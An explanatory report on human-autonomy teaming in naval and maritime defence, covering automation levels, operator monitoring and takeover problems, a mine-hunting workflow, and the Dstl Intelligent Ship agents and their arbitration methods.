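# Human-Autonomy Teaming in Naval and Maritime Defence

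## What human-autonomy teaming means in a navy

In human-autonomy teaming, people and partly autonomous systems work together towards a shared goal, each with its own role and each depending on the other. In a navy, the people may be the team that manages sensors, weapons and tactical decisions from a warship's operations room, or marine engineers, or staff at a console ashore. The systems may be software that proposes how to respond to an incoming missile, or an uncrewed vessel that steers itself through shipping. An "operator" is anyone who directs, supervises or works with such a system.

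Researchers described the idea well before it had its present name. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the experimental literature (Schelble, Barron, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020), traces it to the 1990s, when a NASA report proposed teaming a crew member or flight controller with an "intelligent system". Until then most researchers had treated such software as a subordinate aid.

### Automation, autonomy and agents

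Automation is a machine carrying out a defined process as programmed. For example, an autopilot that holds a heading will keep correcting the rudder to do so, even if that heading leads onto a sandbank. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose its actions within set limits as conditions change. A vessel with some autonomy would go around the sandbank and slow down for a fishing boat, while staying within the area and speed limit its operator set.

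Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, distinguish autonomy from traditional automation by its ability to learn, adapt and reason. Traditional automation follows rules or decision trees and copes badly with situations it wasn't programmed for. The distinction is still a matter of degree, and the boundary moves as new technology becomes ordinary equipment. This is one reason researchers have built numbered scales of automation.

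An agent is a software system that observes, predicts, and then recommends or takes actions. It recommends a course of action, which is a plan or response proposed to a decision maker. Tate and Cooke of Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, use "agent" in this sense in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (2024), where "C2" means command and control.

Schelble and colleagues set a fairly high bar for counting an agent as a team member. The person and the agent must depend on each other in both their activities and their results, the agent must have some independence of action, and the people must recognise it as filling a distinct role that would otherwise need a human. At a minimum, the software must carry out its own proposal once a person approves. Software that only narrows the options, or suggests one, counts as a tool.

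Taken strictly, that rule excludes an agent that only gives a warfare officer a plan. Tate and Cooke don't set this minimum, and their broader usage suits a navy better because an officer with seconds to respond to a missile depends on the software's recommendation whether or not the software could also fire at the missile.

Schelble and colleagues found 76 articles that met their criteria. All of them used simulations, and 57 used military or emergency simulations. The reviewers excluded physical robots because a robot's physical presence may change how people respond to it. The studies therefore apply directly to people who work with software in simulated command posts, but only indirectly to people who supervise boats.

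### Teammate or tool

It is still disputed whether software can be a teammate. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on a forum of human factors specialists, one contributor defends the word, defining a teammate as a member of a mixed, interdependent team whose members have different roles and a common goal. Animals can meet this definition, and the contributor suggests thinking of machine teammates as another species. This view doesn't put the machine in control or require it to resemble a person.

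The defenders also have some experimental support. Schelble and colleagues describe a 1996 study by Nass and colleagues, who made a person and a computer depend on each other in a task. Participants then rated the computer's information more highly, conformed to it more and felt more cooperative. Later experiments found that performance tended to be worse when people saw an agent as a tool. But a navy should be wary of the conformity, because it helps only when the computer is right.

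The best-known opponent of the teammate idea is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he rejects the idea that autonomous machines can exceed or replace human responsibility and creativity, and he calls the stock picture of a human and a robot shaking hands archaic. He prefers the word "supertool". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, says that designers who picture a teammate build for conversation and distributed agency, which blurs who is responsible, while those who picture a tool build for control and predictable results.

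Another objection concerns the definition itself, which requires people to perceive the AI as a teammate. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) points out that this requirement separates teaming from tool use, but amounts to asking people to treat a computer as if it were human. Under this definition, the same software could also be a teammate to one watch and a tool to the next.

Researchers use the label loosely. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) reports that Hughes and Habli examined 53 experimental studies and found that nearly half of this literature concerns something closer to an assistant, where one person and one AI take turns and the person always starts. People outside the research community seem to see the relationship similarly. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, notes that people tend to regard AI as a subordinate. The debate continues in the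 journals, one of which published a set of essays titled *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

Tate and Cooke call it "potentially dangerous to anthropomorphize machine agents", but they add that operators must learn an agent's limits and develop trust in it much as they would with a new colleague, and must train alongside it. The warning matters because past success is weaker evidence of competence in software than in a person. A sailor who has seen a newcomer handle several hard situations can reasonably expect competence in a similar one, but software may perform well in every situation its designers planned for and then fail in one that looks almost the same to a person.

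For a navy, much of the disagreement is about words, because both sides want people to keep command. Hagos and colleagues use the language of teams freely, but they still have operators delegate tasks while keeping overall control of the mission. The two sides still disagree about whether a console should be designed to behave like a conversation partner or an instrument.

### Four arrangements at sea

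Navies can combine people and autonomous systems in four main ways, and one ship may use several of them at once.

In the first, agents advise an operations room, and their advice can conflict. Tate and Cooke, drawing on Dstl's Intelligent Ship experiments, give the example of a navigation agent that looks for a safe passage while a weapons agent requires a different heading for a clear line of sight. A person or a system then has to resolve the conflict between the agents, which is called arbitration.

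The second is a ship with a small crew and machinery that largely runs itself. Rolls-Royce's Automated Chief Engineer, another of the agents in the Dstl work, controls a ship's power and marine systems. Engineers on such a ship spend less time adjusting machinery and more time watching for conditions that the software handles badly. Warships have generally kept a manual mode for failure or damage. Tate and Cooke doubt that future ships will always be able to keep one, because either the systems will be too complex to control manually or the crew will be too small.

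In the third arrangement, remote supervision, operators ashore or in another ship watch over vessels that mostly handle themselves. In a civilian trial described in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five experts each played a captain in a shore control centre responsible for ten ferries. If a ferry developed an anomaly, the captain was to monitor it and, if necessary, take control from a remote driving station. The trial used a real research vessel, which the participants overrode during a live run at sea. Resuming a task that the machine had been doing is called a takeover.

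In the fourth, crewed and uncrewed vessels work as one force. Minehunting is the simplest case. A crewed ship stays outside the suspected minefield while an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) tows a sonar through it, or an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) searches the seabed. This differs from remote supervision because the commander's plan depends on the uncrewed vessel. Losing the vessel that was searching the channel ahead disrupts the whole plan, whereas an operator who loses contact with one ferry of ten has a problem only with that ferry.

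### Situation awareness, the loop and trust

In all four arrangements, a person is responsible for something they are not doing by hand. How well that works depends first on situation awareness. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) sets out the standard account, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perception of the important information, comprehension of what it means, and projection of what will happen next.

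Suppose a radar shows another ship four nautical miles away. Perception is noticing that its range is falling and its bearing is steady. Comprehension is recognising that this means a collision course. Projection is working out that, at a closing speed of 20 knots, the ships will meet in 12 minutes. An operator can have perception without the other two, and an accurate display guarantees only that perception is possible. An operator who has been watching nine other vessels has to rebuild all three before they can usefully take over.

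An operator in the loop must approve each action, while an operator on the loop watches and can intervene. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) tested conditions matching these two roles. Each participant monitored four agents that detected objects and marked them as friendly, neutral or enemy. In the "consent" condition, the participant had to confirm or change each mark. In the "veto" condition, the agent's mark stood unless the participant reviewed and changed it. If a participant's attention wanders, the work stops under consent but continues under veto, including any errors.

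Being in the loop does not guarantee that a person pays attention to the task. An officer who approves every recommendation without examining it is only nominally in the loop. Josten describes how operators become complacent and process less of the raw information behind an automated task. This leads to errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alert, and errors of commission, where the operator follows a wrong instruction from the automation.

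Tate and Cooke expect the division of work to shift with workload, threat and trust. They suggest that operators may need to take manual control in peacetime just to maintain their awareness and experience. They compare the problem with driver assistance in cars, where the driver must always be certain which duties are theirs.

Trust calibration means matching reliance on a system to its actual reliability in the situation at hand. Operators can become complacent and rely on a system too much, or they can rely on it too little. Tate and Cooke report from experience with simpler systems that frustration quickly erodes trust, and that some users then stop using the equipment. Calibration is difficult mostly because reliability depends on the situation. Warships record large amounts of data, but they seldom repeat the same task in the same conditions and rarely meet a serious attack. An agent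 that learns from data will therefore have had little practice at the task it is most needed for, and its operators will have had few chances to see how it performs.

### What sets the sea apart

The research vessel in the ferry trial worked in a sheltered harbour basin over a 5G network. A naval vessel far from the coast has to use satellites or long-range radio, and a submerged one has neither. Within a very short distance, seawater absorbs the radio frequencies that carry most data, so underwater vehicles usually communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. A message to a vehicle 15 kilometres away takes ten seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another ten. The acoustic link also carries far too little data for ordinary live video. Satellite navigation signals do not reach a submerged vehicle either, so its estimate of its own position drifts until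 it surfaces or finds another reference. Under these conditions nobody can be on the loop continuously, so the operator makes the main decisions before the dive, when setting the limits within which the vehicle will operate.

Long missions add further strain. An uncrewed vessel may stay at sea for weeks with no engineer aboard to clear a blocked intake, so a small fault can grow into a large one. Its operators change with every watch, and each has to take over the previous operator's understanding of the situation.

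Warships and uncrewed vessels also share the water with merchant ships, fishing boats and yachts, many of which do not broadcast their position. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) govern how all these vessels give way, and parts of those rules rely on a mariner's judgement.

Salt corrodes connectors and clouds camera lenses, and waves return radar echoes that can hide a small boat. Experiments do not yet reflect these conditions. Tate and Cooke acknowledge that the Dstl trials did not use realistic data and that little is therefore known about how poor data would affect the agents or the people working with them. Yong (2025), in *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, studied the difficulties beginners have operating USVs and concluded that current systems suit them poorly in changing waters, where they must make timely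 decisions under uncertainty. Yong also argues that remote human intervention remains crucial because full autonomy is not achievable in every scenario.

An enemy can also jam a link with noise, or deceive a vessel with false navigation signals and position reports. Operators tend to notice jamming because the picture freezes or the connection drops. Deception can leave the display looking normal, so an operator may keep relying on a system that was dependable the day before. Engineers working on civilian systems can measure reliability and then improve it, but in war an enemy is also trying to reduce it and will choose when to do so.

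### Why navies want it anyway

The most obvious reason to use an uncrewed vessel is that it can enter mined or defended waters without putting a crew at risk. Tate and Cooke describe a current focus on removing people from such environments.

Another reason for teaming is the speed and volume of the work. Tate and Cooke expect threats to become faster, more numerous and less predictable, while sensors deliver more data than a command team can absorb. NATO C2COE, the alliance's centre of excellence for command and control, also justifies human-machine teaming by the growing speed and complexity of operations. O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, makes a similar argument for teams in general, listing the volume, speed and complexity of work among the reasons for bringing in technology, along with innovation and fewer errors. These arguments give reasons to expect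 a benefit but do not measure it.

The last reason is the wish to operate ships with fewer people. Dstl's project aimed to improve decisions and deliberately did not try to show that a ship could sail with a smaller crew. Tate and Cooke think reductions should become possible as the technology matures and earns trust, but they warn that the extra sensors and networks could add work for the remaining maintainers, and that badly judged changes to people's jobs could harm recruitment and retention. They add that a rules-based controller or a person may still be good enough, and cheaper, for many tasks.

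## Dividing tasks between operators and machines

Designers have to decide which tasks people will do, which software will do, and who takes over when something goes wrong. Human factors specialists call this allocation of function. Their best-known tool for it is a list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, published in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts.

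### The Fitts list

According to the list's eleven entries, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule) and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. The simplest way to use the list is to give each task to whichever side does it better.

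In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the British engineering consultancy BMT, Frizell and Weir (2024) call Fitts's 1951 list "remarkably relevant today". Some entries are out of date, because computers now store far more than any person can remember and machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. Fitts and his co-authors had warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Frizell and Weir's description is more accurate for the human limitations, which haven't changed since 1951. People are still bad at doing repetitive work over long periods and just as bad at monitoring a machine that does it.

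A bigger problem is that the list treats each task as separate and assigns it permanently to either a person or a machine. It doesn't say how to assign tasks that both do well or that neither does, and it ignores changes in workload. It also encourages designers to think that a machine can take over one task without changing everyone else's work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. When an autopilot replaces a helmsman, for example, the officer of the watch has to check the autopilot and has one fewer person on the bridge to notice problems.

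Researchers still use Fitts' list as a starting point. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a physical task between a person and a robot when the task involves both positioning and force.

### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can set each stage anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

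Suppose a warship meets a merchant ship at night. The radar tracks the merchant ship (acquiring), and a computer works out how close the two will pass (analysing). The officer of the watch chooses to turn to starboard (deciding), and the autopilot makes the turn (acting). On another warship, a lookout might report the merchant ship by voice and a computer might then order the turn. Both warships are partly automated, but the officer on the first can question a bad estimate from the computer, whereas a computer error on the second turns the ship the wrong way.

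After choosing a setting for each stage, designers ask how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could cause. The deciding stage needs the most caution. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues cite Parasuraman's earlier finding that automating decisions can make a whole system perform worse.

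The model is more useful for organising these questions than for predicting the answers. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often do not match what happens in real workplaces.

### Scales for vessels

Navies and regulators usually want a single number for a system, and several bodies have published scales. The European Defence Agency's SARUMS group, which works on safety rules for crewless vessels, defined six levels of control. The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces them for British operators. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, defines four degrees of autonomy. Frizell and Weir decided that the SARUMS scale suits small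 vessels better than a large warship because it gives the whole vessel one level. They instead adapted the car automation scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, so that designers could apply it to each job aboard.

| Number | SARUMS level of control | Frizell and Weir's level for a warship system | IMO degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operators aboard control the vessel | Operator in control; automation gives alerts and information | None |
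| 1 | A remote operator makes every decision | Operator in control; automation manages minor parts of the task | Crew aboard use automated systems and decision aids |
| 2 | The vessel suggests actions and acts only with permission | Operator in control; automation manages significant parts | Remote control, with seafarers still aboard |
| 3 | The vessel announces an action and carries it out unless the operator objects in time | Automation in control; operator must monitor | Remote control, with nobody aboard |
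| 4 | The vessel acts and reports; the operator may monitor | Automation in control, but only in selected environments | The vessel decides and acts by itself |
| 5 | The vessel acts without notifying anyone | Automation in control in all environments | None |

SARUMS levels 2 and 3 correspond to being in the loop and on the loop, but the SARUMS level numbers don't match the IMO degree numbers. For example, a boat that an operator steers by joystick from the shore is at IMO degree 3 because nobody is aboard, but at SARUMS level 1 because the operator makes every decision.

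Official announcements add to the confusion about autonomy levels. Naval Technology's *Royal Navy projects reach different levels on the path to autonomy* reports that the service wants "degree four" for its underwater vehicles, with nobody in the loop but someone on it. For a submerged vehicle, "on the loop" can only mean occasional contact. A level number is therefore of little use without the name of its scale and a description of what the operator does.

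### The argument against levels 3 and 4

Frizell and Weir care most about the step from level 2 to level 3 on their scale, where control passes from the operator to the automation and the operator becomes a monitor. They warn that automation tends to fail suddenly, which leaves the operator no time to get back into the task. It also tends to fail in the most complex situations, when a person who hasn't been following events is least able to help. They accept level 3 for tasks as short as parking a car, because a driver can stay attentive for that long.

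At level 4 the operator doesn't have to monitor, and Frizell and Weir think this can work in a car. If the software can drive only on motorways, it can predict when the motorway will end and warn the driver well in advance. This formal handover gives the driver time to look around and prepare, and the car can pull over if the driver isn't ready.

The crew of a warship in action may get no such warning. If a missile hit disables an automated damage-control system, an operator has to take over at once, in a situation the software could not handle and that may have no established correct response. The operator may have had no part in the task until then, may be out of practice, and may have a different main duty. Frizell and Weir expect at least one of these difficulties in any takeover of this kind, and probably several.

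They also find a paradox in level 4. If a system can run alone only occasionally, it saves little work. If it can run alone nearly all the time, its operators get almost no practice and lose the skill they would need in an emergency. Adding a second automated system to take over if the first fails may not help either. If the second system also fails, the operator takes over even later, with more damage to deal with.

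Frizell and Weir give an example of how designers can create such a job without meaning to. A team leader supervises several operators, each responsible for one subtask with some help from automation. Each operator controls their own subtask, so no post is above level 2. To save crew, designers then automate two of the posts and have one remaining operator monitor both. They have replaced two people with two automated processes, but they have also created a level 3 job. Nobody analysed that job or asked whether one person could do it, because it was only what remained after the two posts had gone. This mistake is harder to see on a whole ship than in a team this small, especially if the designers believe that each process is fully autonomous and have overlooked some part of the task that it does not cover.

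Frizell and Weir conclude that designers should avoid levels 3 and 4 on a warship where possible. Designers should instead either leave an operator in control with help, or find a task small enough to automate completely and accept that the automation will sometimes fail with nobody to step in. The second option suits equipment the ship can do without, or a system that fails so rarely that the benefit outweighs the risk.

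This argument rests on general knowledge about people and experience with cars, and the paper reports no trial on a ship. Its premise about monitoring is sound, but the dividing line at level 2 is less convincing. An operator whose automation handles both course and speed is "in control" at level 2, but has little to do except watch. SAE's standard requires the driver to supervise constantly at level 2, whereas at level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over when prompted. Much of the monitoring that Frizell and Weir object to can therefore happen at a level they recommend.

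### Formal handovers at sea

The argument also applies less to some vessels than to others. Operators of an uncrewed survey boat can usually mark on a chart where its automation will reach its limits. The Society of Maritime Industries gives the example of a vessel that operates at SARUMS level 4 on an ocean passage and at level 1 in an area where a shore station manages traffic. Operators can plan that handover days ahead. Lynch and colleagues note that ships move slowly compared with aircraft, which leaves more time for decisions, although a heavy ship also has to begin a manoeuvre earlier. If nobody is ready to take over, a small boat in open water can often stop, but stopping is unsafe for a boat in a busy shipping lane or a warship under attack.

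A navy may also have no choice about employing people to monitor automated systems, because Lynch and colleagues expect regulations to require someone who watches the systems and intervenes if necessary. Frizell and Weir say people perform this role badly. They say anyone who may have to take over needs training, regular experience, and enough time to understand the situation first.

The Royal Navy's *Future of mine warfare takes steps forward with latest trials* (2024) describes a trial in Weymouth Bay of the uncrewed boat Apollo at "Degree 3", or conditional automation. Apollo followed a pre-programmed mission and avoided hazards while operators ashore continuously checked its data feeds. The officer in charge called the results impressive, but the announcement does not report how often operators intervened or any measure of their attention. It therefore provides evidence about the boat's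 path-planning but very little about whether people can do the monitoring.

### Two axes in place of one scale

The Royal Navy has also looked for a better way to describe these arrangements. UDT's *The Navy's insights into seamless integration of maritime unmanned systems* (2024), the outline of a conference talk, recommends dropping linear scales for a system with two axes, one for human involvement and one for control. The British code of practice sets out a version that the Royal Navy proposed. The first axis describes the automation:

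- State 1: no automation.
- State 2: the system follows simple tasks, such as holding a course.
- State 3: the system pursues a goal, such as surveying an area.
- State 4: the system plans, acts and chooses follow-on actions within the operator's intent.

The second axis, from A to D, describes oversight. At A, the vehicle is controlled from on board. At B, an operator has continuous remote control of variables such as speed and heading. At C, the vehicle chooses its own actions and supervision may be intermittent, so one operator may supervise several vehicles. At D, there is no supervision. A survey vehicle that chooses its own path under occasional supervision would be at 3C, and the same vehicle without supervision would be at 3D.

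A two-part label such as 3C separates how capable the machine is from how closely people supervise it, which a single number cannot do. But it doesn't fully capture the case that worries Frizell and Weir. Apollo chose its own path, which suggests condition C, but its operators watched it continuously. The label would be the same whether they watched the screens for six hours straight or checked them every ten minutes. It also doesn't record how much warning an operator would get before having to take over.

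Both kinds of label suit a single function better than a whole vessel. The code of practice describes a vessel that navigates at SARUMS level 4 while its payload operates at level 2. The Royal Navy (2025) divides the human work similarly on a new type of uncrewed boat. One person pilots the boat while another runs the onboard systems and helps manage the live data.

### Changing the division during a mission

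The simplest approach is for designers to fix the division of tasks before the ship sails. Everyone can then learn who does what, but an operator may have nothing to do in the morning and far too much in the afternoon.

Operators can also choose the level of automation themselves, which researchers call adaptable automation. The Royal Navy's scheme, for example, lets an operator return to full manual control for safety or tactical reasons. The operator then always knows which tasks the machine is doing, but choosing takes attention, and operators most need to hand over a task when they have little time to think about it.

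In adaptive automation, the software itself changes the level of automation when it detects a trigger, such as a high workload or a vessel leaving its permitted area. A busy operator does not have to choose the level, but this can leave them unsure which tasks are theirs. As a compromise, the software can propose a change for the operator to accept or reject.

A lost link changes the division of tasks under any of these schemes. At SARUMS level 2 the vessel needs permission to act, so without a link it has to wait or follow a fallback plan. Level 3 is more dangerous because the vessel acts unless the operator objects within a set time, and an operator who has lost the link cannot object. Unless designers program the software to check that its message arrived, it will treat the lack of a reply as consent.

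TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, built a framework for managing such changes called the Social Artificial Intelligence Layer, or SAIL (van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, 2019). It separates the software that does a task, such as planning a drone's route, from "social" modules that coordinate the work with people. A social module might turn a commander's order to "secure the area" into instructions for the route planner, or select the planner's results that the commander needs to see. Because the modules are separate from the task software, navies could add them to an autonomous system they already own.

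The modules and people exchange messages in a common language that includes requests, proposals, acceptances and refusals. A drone that is ordered to return to base could reply that its battery is too low, or propose another route because the direct one crosses enemy fire. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that it is still difficult to define exactly how much latitude such an order leaves. A navy would have to define this latitude before it let software negotiate.

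Operators and machines also make "work agreements", which require or forbid a machine to do something in certain circumstances. For example, one ground robot must notify its operator when it detects a possible hostile target, and one drone must not fly over a particular village. *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements* (Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx, 2018) applies the idea to disaster response teams that have to reallocate tasks as conditions change.

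One of the working relationships in the TNO framework is management by exception, where machines work alone until they need help. This is close to what Frizell and Weir advise against. In TNO's surveillance example, a base commander has little work and little awareness while drones patrol normally, then has to understand an anomaly as fast as possible. To prepare the commander, a social module in the software gives an update when a drone may soon need assistance, before any request for help. That would help with a gradual problem, such as worsening weather, but much less with sudden damage. TNO's prototype controlled a swarm of simulated drones, which shows that the design can run but not how well a briefed commander would take over. The Dutch navy, TNO and the research institute MARIN are now studying such questions for a whole fleet. *Crewed–Uncrewed Teaming* (van den Oever and Heeman,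 2026) describes their use of simulators to develop ways of running crewed and uncrewed ships together.

### A mine hunt, step by step

Van Diggelen and colleagues observe that in mine hunting, another of TNO's examples, the team usually has plenty of time to prepare. It needs that time to make work agreements that cover unexpected situations, because the vehicles may have to solve problems while out of contact.

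The older method of mine countermeasures (MCM) is to do every task in sequence, from detection to engagement. Several vehicles can do some of those tasks at the same time, and *A framework for collaborative and adaptive MCM mission management* argues that planning and evaluation therefore have to change. In 2024 a team of just five Royal Navy specialists joined a NATO exercise in the Baltic with an autonomous vehicle that scans the seabed by sonar and a remotely operated vehicle that sends its operator live video. With similar equipment, the work could reasonably be divided as follows.

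In an underwater search, the operator chooses the area, lane spacing, time limit and emergency rules, and the vehicle then steers itself along the lanes. To search an area two kilometres by one with a sonar that covers a strip 100 metres wide, the vehicle needs ten lanes totalling 20 kilometres, which take about three and a half hours at three knots. During that time it sends only short acoustic reports of its position and condition. If these stop, it carries on, because the agreed rules cover a loss of contact. It surfaces at a set time and place. If it doesn't appear, the team searches for it and treats its lanes as unsearched.

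This is close to the small, complete task that Frizell and Weir would automate fully, since losing a vehicle means losing money and time but no lives. But a vehicle with a fouled sonar could follow all ten lanes perfectly and record nothing useful. Someone has to check the quality of the recording before the commander calls the area searched, and designers who automate only the steering may forget to give anyone that job.

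**Detection.** Software marks echoes that stand out from the seabed, either aboard the vehicle or after its return. During the dive, the vehicle can send only a position and a short description of each contact. If it has no link, it stores the contacts for the operator to see later. The operator's main decision is made beforehand, when they set how strong an echo must be for the software to mark it. If the threshold is high, the software may discard a mine without anyone seeing it, and if it is low, someone has to review hundreds of rocks.

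**Classification.** The software ranks the contacts by how much they resemble mines, and an operator studies the images and decides which contacts are mine-like. If the images cannot reach the ship, this step waits until the vehicle returns. If agreed beforehand, the vehicle could use the delay to pass doubtful contacts again from another angle. It should not remove any contacts from the list, because an operator can correct a false alarm but not an omission they don't know about.

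To identify each mine-like contact, the ship sends out the remotely operated vehicle with a camera. The operator steers the vehicle, so control drops from SARUMS level 4 during the search to level 1. The operator's console receives positions and sonar images, and the vehicle sends back live video through a cable. The operator decides whether the object is a mine and, if so, what type. If the cable fails, the vehicle stops or surfaces, depending on its settings, and the team continues to treat the contact as a mine.

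**Neutralisation.** The operator sends the confirmed position and type to the commander, who decides whether to destroy the mine or route ships around it. If the commander approves, a vehicle places a charge under the operator's control, and the operator fires it once people and vehicles are clear. The search could continue without word from the operator, but the charge must stay safe if the link drops before the order to fire arrives. Under the Royal Navy's state 4, a vehicle could instead clear the mine-like objects it has detected without consulting its operator. That would remove the person from both identification and the decision to fire, and whether a navy may do so depends on who has authority to use the weapon.

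## AI agents in a warship's operations room

An air-defence team in a warship's operations room may have about a minute to plan, while a minehunting team usually has hours. Several software agents may also be giving the air-defence team conflicting advice. Dstl's Intelligent Ship project simulated a team of this kind and had naval officers work with it.

### Three phases and a test network

In the first phase, which ended in November 2020, companies built the first agents and a network to connect them. In the second, which ended in March 2022, they developed ten agents, connected them and held four evaluation events with officers. The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which pays outside companies to develop ideas for the British defence ministry, spent £1 million on the first phase and £2 million on the second, according to its *£1.7 million available for Intelligent Ship*.

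The third phase corrected a weakness in the first two. In *The Intelligent Ship* (2023), its call for bids, DASA admitted that the earlier work had "effectively overlaid" the operators onto a finished system through a set of unrelated screens. Bidders for the third phase had to design the operators' roles and the software together, for a narrower set of tasks, and write scenarios that would make the agents disagree more often. DASA suggested focusing on air defence but was open to alternatives. Naval News' *UK looks to explore human-autonomy teams for naval C2* links the results to the Type 83, a planned air-defence ship.

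*The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, a 2022 account of the second phase by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, explains how the network, called ISAIN (Intelligent Ship Artificial Intelligence Network), works. An agent that needs information sends a request to ISAIN, which selects the agent that should answer. The navigation agent can therefore find out how much power is available without knowing which agent manages the engines, and engineers can replace the engine agent without changing the navigation agent. ISAIN also converts each agent's data into a common format and can hold an agent's output until a person approves it.

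The conversion was harder than it sounds because the agents, according to Cooke and Tate's *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (2023), differed in how they expressed time, heading and position. For example, if one agent measures headings from true north and another from magnetic north, software that compares their advice can find a conflict where there is none, or miss a real one.

### The agents

TACNAV, the navigation agent, looks for routes that comply with the COLREGs. It can also choose a heading for naval tasks such as recovering a small boat or giving a weapon a clear line of fire. Rolls-Royce's Artificial Chief Engineer (ACE), which Tate and Cooke call the "Automated" Chief Engineer, manages power and propulsion. When the ship is damaged, IBIS estimates how long each repair will take and ranks the repairs by what the command most needs. SYCOIEA assesses whether an aircraft or missile is a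 threat and proposes a response. CIAO arbitrates when agents' proposals conflict, and a display called IRIS presents the result to the operator.

Three other agents work mainly on plans. KNOT turns written naval orders into data that other agents can search, GALILEO breaks a mission into tasks, and AFPO tests possible plans and raises an alert when events drift away from the chosen one. Red Mirror predicts what an enemy will do next. Tate and colleagues grouped the agents by the decision they contribute to:

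| Decision | Agents | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the route | KNOT, GALILEO, AFPO, ACE, TACNAV | Commanding officer |
| Updating the route as events change | TACNAV, AFPO, ACE, IRIS, SYCOIEA | Officer of the watch |
| Fighting an outside threat | SYCOIEA, TACNAV, Red Mirror | Air warfare officer, principal warfare officer |
| Dealing with fire, flood and damage | SYCOIEA, TACNAV, ACE, IBIS | Principal warfare officer, marine engineering officer |

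TACNAV appears in every row because almost anything a warship does affects which headings it can take. For the same reason, TACNAV's advice often conflicts with another agent's.

### One air-defence decision

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. If it is heading for the ship, it will arrive in 80 seconds.

The combat system first turns the radar echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position, height, course and speed. ISAIN passes the track to SYCOIEA, which classes the object as a threat, while Red Mirror predicts the attacker's next move. SYCOIEA then proposes turning to port to give the best weapon a clear line of fire, then shooting. TACNAV proposes holding course because there is a shoal to port. ACE reports how much power the ship has for a fast turn, which is another constraint.

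CIAO compares the two proposals and recommends one, and IRIS shows the recommendation to the air warfare officer. Depending on the mode, SYCOIEA either waits for the officer to accept it or goes ahead unless the officer vetoes it. Once the officer has chosen, the combat system assigns the weapon, the ship turns to the heading and ACE adjusts the engines accordingly.

If the agents take 10 seconds, the turn takes 20 and the defending missile's flight takes 15, the officer has 35 seconds left to decide. That is enough to check one or two facts, such as the depth of water to port, but not to work through the whole problem again. The value of the officer's approval therefore depends on the quality of the explanation that comes with the recommendation.

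The project could test only part of this sequence in the second phase. Cooke and Tate explain that most areas had just one agent, so there was little to arbitrate outside navigation. IRIS arrived late, which left few chances to evaluate it. The system also had no single source for the mission's priorities, and some agents had to infer them from the command's stated aim or the state of damage. An arbitrator may therefore be comparing proposals that serve different priorities.

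### Four ways to arbitrate

CIAO used reinforcement learning. For the third phase, Tate and Cooke compared this with three other techniques, judging each by how well it explains its choices, how fast it decides and how much complexity it can handle. They publish no ratings, but the shoal example shows the main differences. In a hypothetical case, turning gives a 90% chance of stopping the missile and a 4% chance of running aground, while holding course gives a 70% chance of stopping it with no risk of grounding.

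A rules-based arbitrator follows instructions that experts wrote in advance, such as "turn towards shallow water only if a confirmed missile is inbound". It answers almost instantly, and the officer can read the rule it applied. But ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and the experts may not have planned for the one that occurs.

An optimisation algorithm searches for the option with the best score. If a missile hit counts as a loss of 1 and a grounding as a loss of *w*, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.04*w* for turning and 0.3 for holding course. Turning is therefore better if a grounding is less than five times as bad as a hit. The officer can see this reasoning, but someone had to choose *w*, probably months earlier and ashore. The search also slows down as the number of options grows. With 72 headings, five speeds and six weapon choices, there are 2,160 options to score,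 and each further missile multiplies the weapon choices.

In reinforcement learning, the software practises on many simulated attacks and learns which choices earn the most reward in total. Training takes a long time, but the trained agent responds quickly, even to situations too complicated for written rules. This method's decisions are the hardest of the four to explain, because they depend on thousands of learned numbers. Designers still have to weigh a hit against a grounding when they set the rewards, but the trade-off is hidden there. The simulator also limits what the agent can learn. If simulated missiles never swerve, the agent won't have learned how to respond to one that does.

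Bayesian methods start with a prior belief and update it as evidence arrives. Suppose that 20% of tracks are missiles and the rest are aircraft, and that the radar then picks up a signal that 90% of missiles and 10% of aircraft emit. The probability of a missile rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. These methods suit decisions where the main doubt is what the object is, and the software can show the officer which evidence changed the estimate. Small models run fast, but those with many linked variables can be slow. The prior is the weak point because the 20% came from peacetime traffic or somebody's guess, and an enemy will try to make its missiles look like aircraft.

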